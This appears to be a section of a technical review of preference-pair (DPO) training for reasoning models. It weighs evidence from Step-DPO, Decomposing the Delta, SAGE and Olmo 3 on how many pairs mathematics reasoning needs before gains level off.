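The usual way to build preference pairs for reasoning starts with problems that have known answers. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. A correct solution becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one becomes the rejected answer, so a problem gives a pair only if the model solves it in some attempts and fails in others. As a model improves, the same problems supply fewer pairs. With four attempts, the chance of getting a pair is 88% for a problem the model solves half the time, but only 19% for one it solves 95% of the time.

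A pair can also compare single steps. For *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) collected solutions with wrong final answers and located the first wrong step in each, by hand or with GPT-4. The model then wrote new continuations from the last correct step. If one reached the right answer, its first step became the chosen response and the original wrong step became the rejected one. The prompt was the problem plus the correct steps before the error.

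One of their problems asks for the smallest positive x such that x + 4609 and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. Three correct steps reduce this to finding the remainder of −2505. The chosen step correctly gets 3. The rejected step adds 2520 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15.

Finding the wrong step takes the most work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several ways to automate it, including tree search, stronger models used as judges, and process reward models, which score individual steps.

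Preference data that pairs a strong model's solution with a weak model's can be built without an answer key. For Olmo 3 Think, the Olmo team made these pairs with the same large and small Qwen 3 models it used for the Instruct version, but had both models reason at length before answering.

### Why the curve might differ from chat

Reasoning errors occur at particular steps, but DPO compares whole solutions. Identical opening text would cancel out of the margin m, but two solutions written separately rarely match word for word, so DPO makes the correct steps in the rejected solution less likely along with the wrong one. With many pairs, this effect should partly average out, because similar correct steps also appear in chosen solutions. Adding whole-solution pairs could therefore keep improving performance beyond the number at which step-level pairs stop helping, since step-level pairs avoid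 the problem by putting the correct steps in the prompt.

Response length also affects how quickly a pair loses its gradient weight. With β at 0.1, a increase of about 7% in per-token probability is enough to remove most of that weight for a 300-token chat answer. For 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.2% is enough, so a pair can lose most of its influence before any particular step has become much more likely.

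*GPO* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to compare steps. A step's advantage A is how much it raises the expected final reward, compared with the average next step the reference model would take. If the labels on step-level pairs follow the advantage, the best model under step-level DPO is also the best model under a reinforcement learning objective that weights each step by exp(A/β). With β at 0.4, a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points gets 1.65 times the weight of a neutral step. Phi-4's single-token pairs used a similar measure of success, which may be why they improved MATH scores more than a much larger set of full-answer pairs did.

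A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so preference labels for mathematics should contain fewer mistakes than a judge's labels for chat answers. Performance should therefore level off at a higher point as pairs are added. But a correct final answer can follow from wrong steps, and Lai and colleagues had to filter out chosen steps that were incorrect.

### Five thousand and ten thousand step-level pairs

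Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2 models on 299,000 worked solutions and then on step-level pairs. The table shows accuracy on the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.8% | 61.7% |
| DPO, 5,000 whole-solution pairs | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | 55.8% | 64.1% |
| Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs | 55.8% | 64.7% |

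Doubling the number of step-level pairs did not improve the smaller model's score and raised the larger model's by 0.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the larger model's gain could be noise. Training made eight passes over the 10,000 pairs for the smaller model and four for the larger one. This repetition could hide some of the value of new pairs.

Plain DPO barely improved either model, and *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) also describes it as less effective for long mathematical solutions than for chat. The source of the chosen step also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter model reached only 55.1% when the corrections came from GPT-4 instead of from the model itself.

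In a later test reported in *Step-KTO* (2025), Step-DPO scored 56.8% on 500 MATH problems after one round of training, while a method that also uses the correctness of the final answer scored 59.4%. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference is only weak evidence that the second method is better.

### The top 1,000 to 5,000 of 16,500 pairs

The most direct test of dataset size is in *Decomposing the Delta* by Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They trained Nemotron-8B, which already reasons well, on pairs built from 16,500 mathematics problems. s1, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote the chosen solutions, and a 3-billion-parameter version of it wrote the rejected ones.

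A judge model rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities: use of the facts given in the problem, overall strategy, coherence between steps, accurate calculation and lack of irrelevant text. For each quality, the researchers trained on the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in its rating.

Training Nemotron-8B on the top 1,000 pairs raised its accuracy by up to 2 points on a group of easier mathematics benchmarks, 2.3 points on a group of four harder ones and 0.8 points on science. Training on all 16,500 pairs raised its average on the harder group from 56.4% to about 60%, and every set of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that result. The best 1,000 pairs gave roughly two-thirds of the full set's gain on the harder group with 6% of the data. Choosing pairs by step coherence worked most consistently.

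Lee and colleagues report no results for random subsets of any size, so their results do not show that selection made the small sets work. In chat, a random tenth of the data sometimes did as well as all of it, and 5,000 random pairs might have matched the full data here too. The 2.3-point figure also comes from the best of five sets, and picking the best favours lucky results.

Differences of 0.65 points are too small to interpret. The harder group includes two AIME exams with 30 problems each, which the model attempted 16 times, and two larger benchmarks that it attempted once. Randomness in the model's answers alone could give the group average a standard error of up to 1.2 points. The researchers trained each model until its loss converged and kept the best checkpoint from just before that point. This makes over-training on the full set less likely, but it also means the number of updates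 may have differed between dataset sizes.

### Quality gap and correctness

Lee and colleagues also kept the weak model fixed and used increasingly strong models to write the chosen solutions. The average gap in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on the judge's scale. Mathematics scores barely changed, while science and coding scores rose steadily, even though all the training problems were mathematical. The researchers suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much. It averaged 91% on the easier group before training. Part of the plateau in the size experiment may therefore be due to the model and benchmarks used, and a weaker model might have kept improving beyond 5,000 pairs.

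Another of their experiments casts doubt on the value of checkable answers. They built four datasets from one set of 3,500 problems and a single model's solutions, with one dataset for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions. Nemotron-8B averaged 71.1% on all the mathematics benchmarks before training. Pairs with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one raised this to 73.0%, and pairs of two incorrect solutions raised it to 71.9%. Even pairs with an incorrect chosen solution and a correct rejected one brought a gain.

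If reversed labels also help, much of the gain must come from something other than learning which answer is right. Lee and colleagues attribute it to differences in reasoning quality. But the solution marked as preferred in a reversed pair should usually have the worse reasoning, which makes this explanation less convincing. Picking the best checkpoint could explain some of the smaller gains, if the researchers used benchmark scores to pick it. Either way, correct labels added only about a point, too little to show that they delay saturation.

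### A set of 4,134 pairs

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, compared a full set of preference pairs with a random subset. They started from 3,000 pairs released with Light-R1, an open project for training reasoning models, and kept 1,659 after removing repeated problems and pairs whose two solutions gave the same final answer. They then added 2,475 new pairs, using a small reasoning model to generate the incorrect solutions.

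They trained with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) instead of DPO. NCA has a separate loss term for each answer, which helps keep the chosen answer's probability from falling, as it often does under DPO. That fall is part of how DPO over-optimizes, so performance may start to decline later with NCA than with DPO.

The next table gives average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows SAGE, the paper's selection method, which rescores the pairs during training and favours those the model currently ranks wrongly with high confidence. SAGE started with all the pairs and ended with 40% of them. The random subset was the same size as SAGE's, which would be roughly 2,900 pairs if the share SAGE used fell steadily.

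| Model | Before | Random subset | All 4,134 pairs | Selected during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 35.5 | 35.4 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.1 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.1 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |

Training on all the pairs beat training on the random subset for every model, by an average of 1.5 points. Most of that lead comes from two competition tests with only 30 and 40 problems, and without them it falls to 0.6 points. Wu, Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with five seeds on the smallest model. The full set averaged 36.1 and the random subset 35.3, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Training on the random subset barely improved on the starting model or made it worse, so these results do not support the idea that any few thousand reasoning pairs are enough.

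They also found that a pair's usefulness changes as the model learns. When they ranked all the pairs by selection score early and late in training, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. A subset fixed in advance, like those in *Decomposing the Delta*, may therefore contain many pairs that stop being useful partway through training. SAGE beat the full set on all four models. On the smallest, the difference was 1.2 points over five seeds, which is unlikely to be chance.

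### When imitation stops working

Olmo 3 Think had already trained on about 2.3 million examples, most with long reasoning, before DPO. The Olmo team tested whether the preference pairs could still improve a development version with 7 billion parameters. They averaged its scores across ten benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
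|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers made it worse, but using DPO to contrast the same answers with a weak model's made it better. The team thinks imitation hurt because the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already learned from, while the difference between the chosen answers and the weak model's could still teach it something useful. Preference pairs may therefore still help after SFT on the same problems has plateaued.

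The final set had 200,000 pairs, but only about 19,400 of its prompts were mathematical and 23,400 were about coding. The number of pairs aimed directly at these skills was therefore much closer to the numbers used in the other studies. Pairs on other subjects may also have helped, as mathematics pairs improved science and coding for Lee and colleagues.

### The best number of pairs before reinforcement learning

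Reasoning models are often trained further after DPO. The Olmo team ran the same reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
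| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The DPO model led by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 after it. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that the model would not have learned most of what it learned from the pairs through reinforcement learning alone, at least within 1,000 steps.

How much of the lead remained after reinforcement learning varied by test. On AIME 2025, it shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. On IFEval, DPO had lowered the model's score by 2 points, and reinforcement learning removed nearly all of that deficit. A team that chose its dataset size from the scores right after DPO would give too much weight to gains and losses that reinforcement learning largely erases.

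Those scores can also miss improvements that matter later. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several attempts at one problem, and the model learns nothing if they all fail. If DPO raised the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 5%, the score on a benchmark that allows one attempt would barely change. But the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds would rise from 8% to 34%, so the model would have something to learn from about four times as often. In the Olmo team's tests, DPO increased the share of AIME problems that the model could solve at least once in up to 32 attempts.

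When reinforcement learning follows DPO, the best number of pairs is the one that gives the best model after both stages. It could be larger or smaller than the number that scores highest after DPO alone. For the Instruct version, the team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO models before choosing between them. One had the best average score, and the other had a slightly lower average but answers that read better. Doing this for every dataset size would take a lot of computing time. The reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model originally took about 15 days, and still took six after the team improved its software.

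### Adding mathematics and coding pairs to a general set

Lambert and colleagues added synthetic mathematics and coding pairs to Tülu 3's preference mix to improve reasoning, but neither addition improved the skill it targeted. Djuhera and colleagues later had more success when they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs to UltraMix, although their average score also covered many other skills.

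The prompts were probably not the problem in Tülu 3. Olmo 3 Think's preference set includes about 18,000 synthetic mathematics and coding prompts from the Tülu 3 project, with new answers. No experiment isolated the effect of these prompts, but the set as a whole clearly improved reasoning.

A lack of contrast between the answers is a more likely cause. The Olmo team had this problem when it updated the Tülu 3 method for the Instruct model, with stronger models writing the answers and a stronger GPT model judging them. The new data gave an average of 55.4 on nine benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 from the team's older preference data. The average rose to 57.4 after the team included answers from weak models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

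Pairs that matched answers from the large Qwen model with answers from the small one did about as well overall, at 57.6, but raised the MATH score from 65.5 to 79.1, compared with 72.6 for the improved GPT-judged pairs. Combining both kinds gave an average of 60.4 and a MATH score of 80.0. In these experiments, the choice of answers changed mathematics scores much more than doubling the data did for Lai and colleagues.

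### Whether reasoning saturates later than chat

The main evidence that reasoning performance saturates at a larger number of pairs than chat performance is the AIME scores in the Olmo 3 sweep. These scores allow a fair comparison with chat because the same models were also evaluated on AlpacaEval. But scores on ZebraLogic's puzzles peaked as early as the chat scores, so the sweep supports later saturation for competition mathematics, not for reasoning in general.

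Differences in how well the models performed before DPO explain much of the disagreement with the smaller studies. Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 after SFT, and DPO raised this to 23.5%. Nemotron-8B already scored 61% on the same exam before Lee and colleagues applied DPO. A model that has not yet learned to write long solutions can gain a lot from pairs that teach it to, and some of the continued rise in the Olmo sweep probably came from longer answers. For a model that already reasons at length, a few thousand pairs may give most of the gain available from DPO.

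Step-DPO fits this pattern only partly. Its largest model gained 3.0 points from 10,000 pairs when it started from basic SFT, but only 1.4 when it started from Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which had already been through preference training. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving at 5,000 pairs, even though its MATH score of 56% left much room for improvement. Its pairs all came from the first mistake in each of its own solutions, so later pairs may have repeated errors that earlier pairs had already corrected.

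On balance, the evidence suggests that in models still weak at competition mathematics, performance on it peaks at a larger number of preference pairs than performance on chat does. The evidence does not support a general rule that reasoning needs more pairs than chat.
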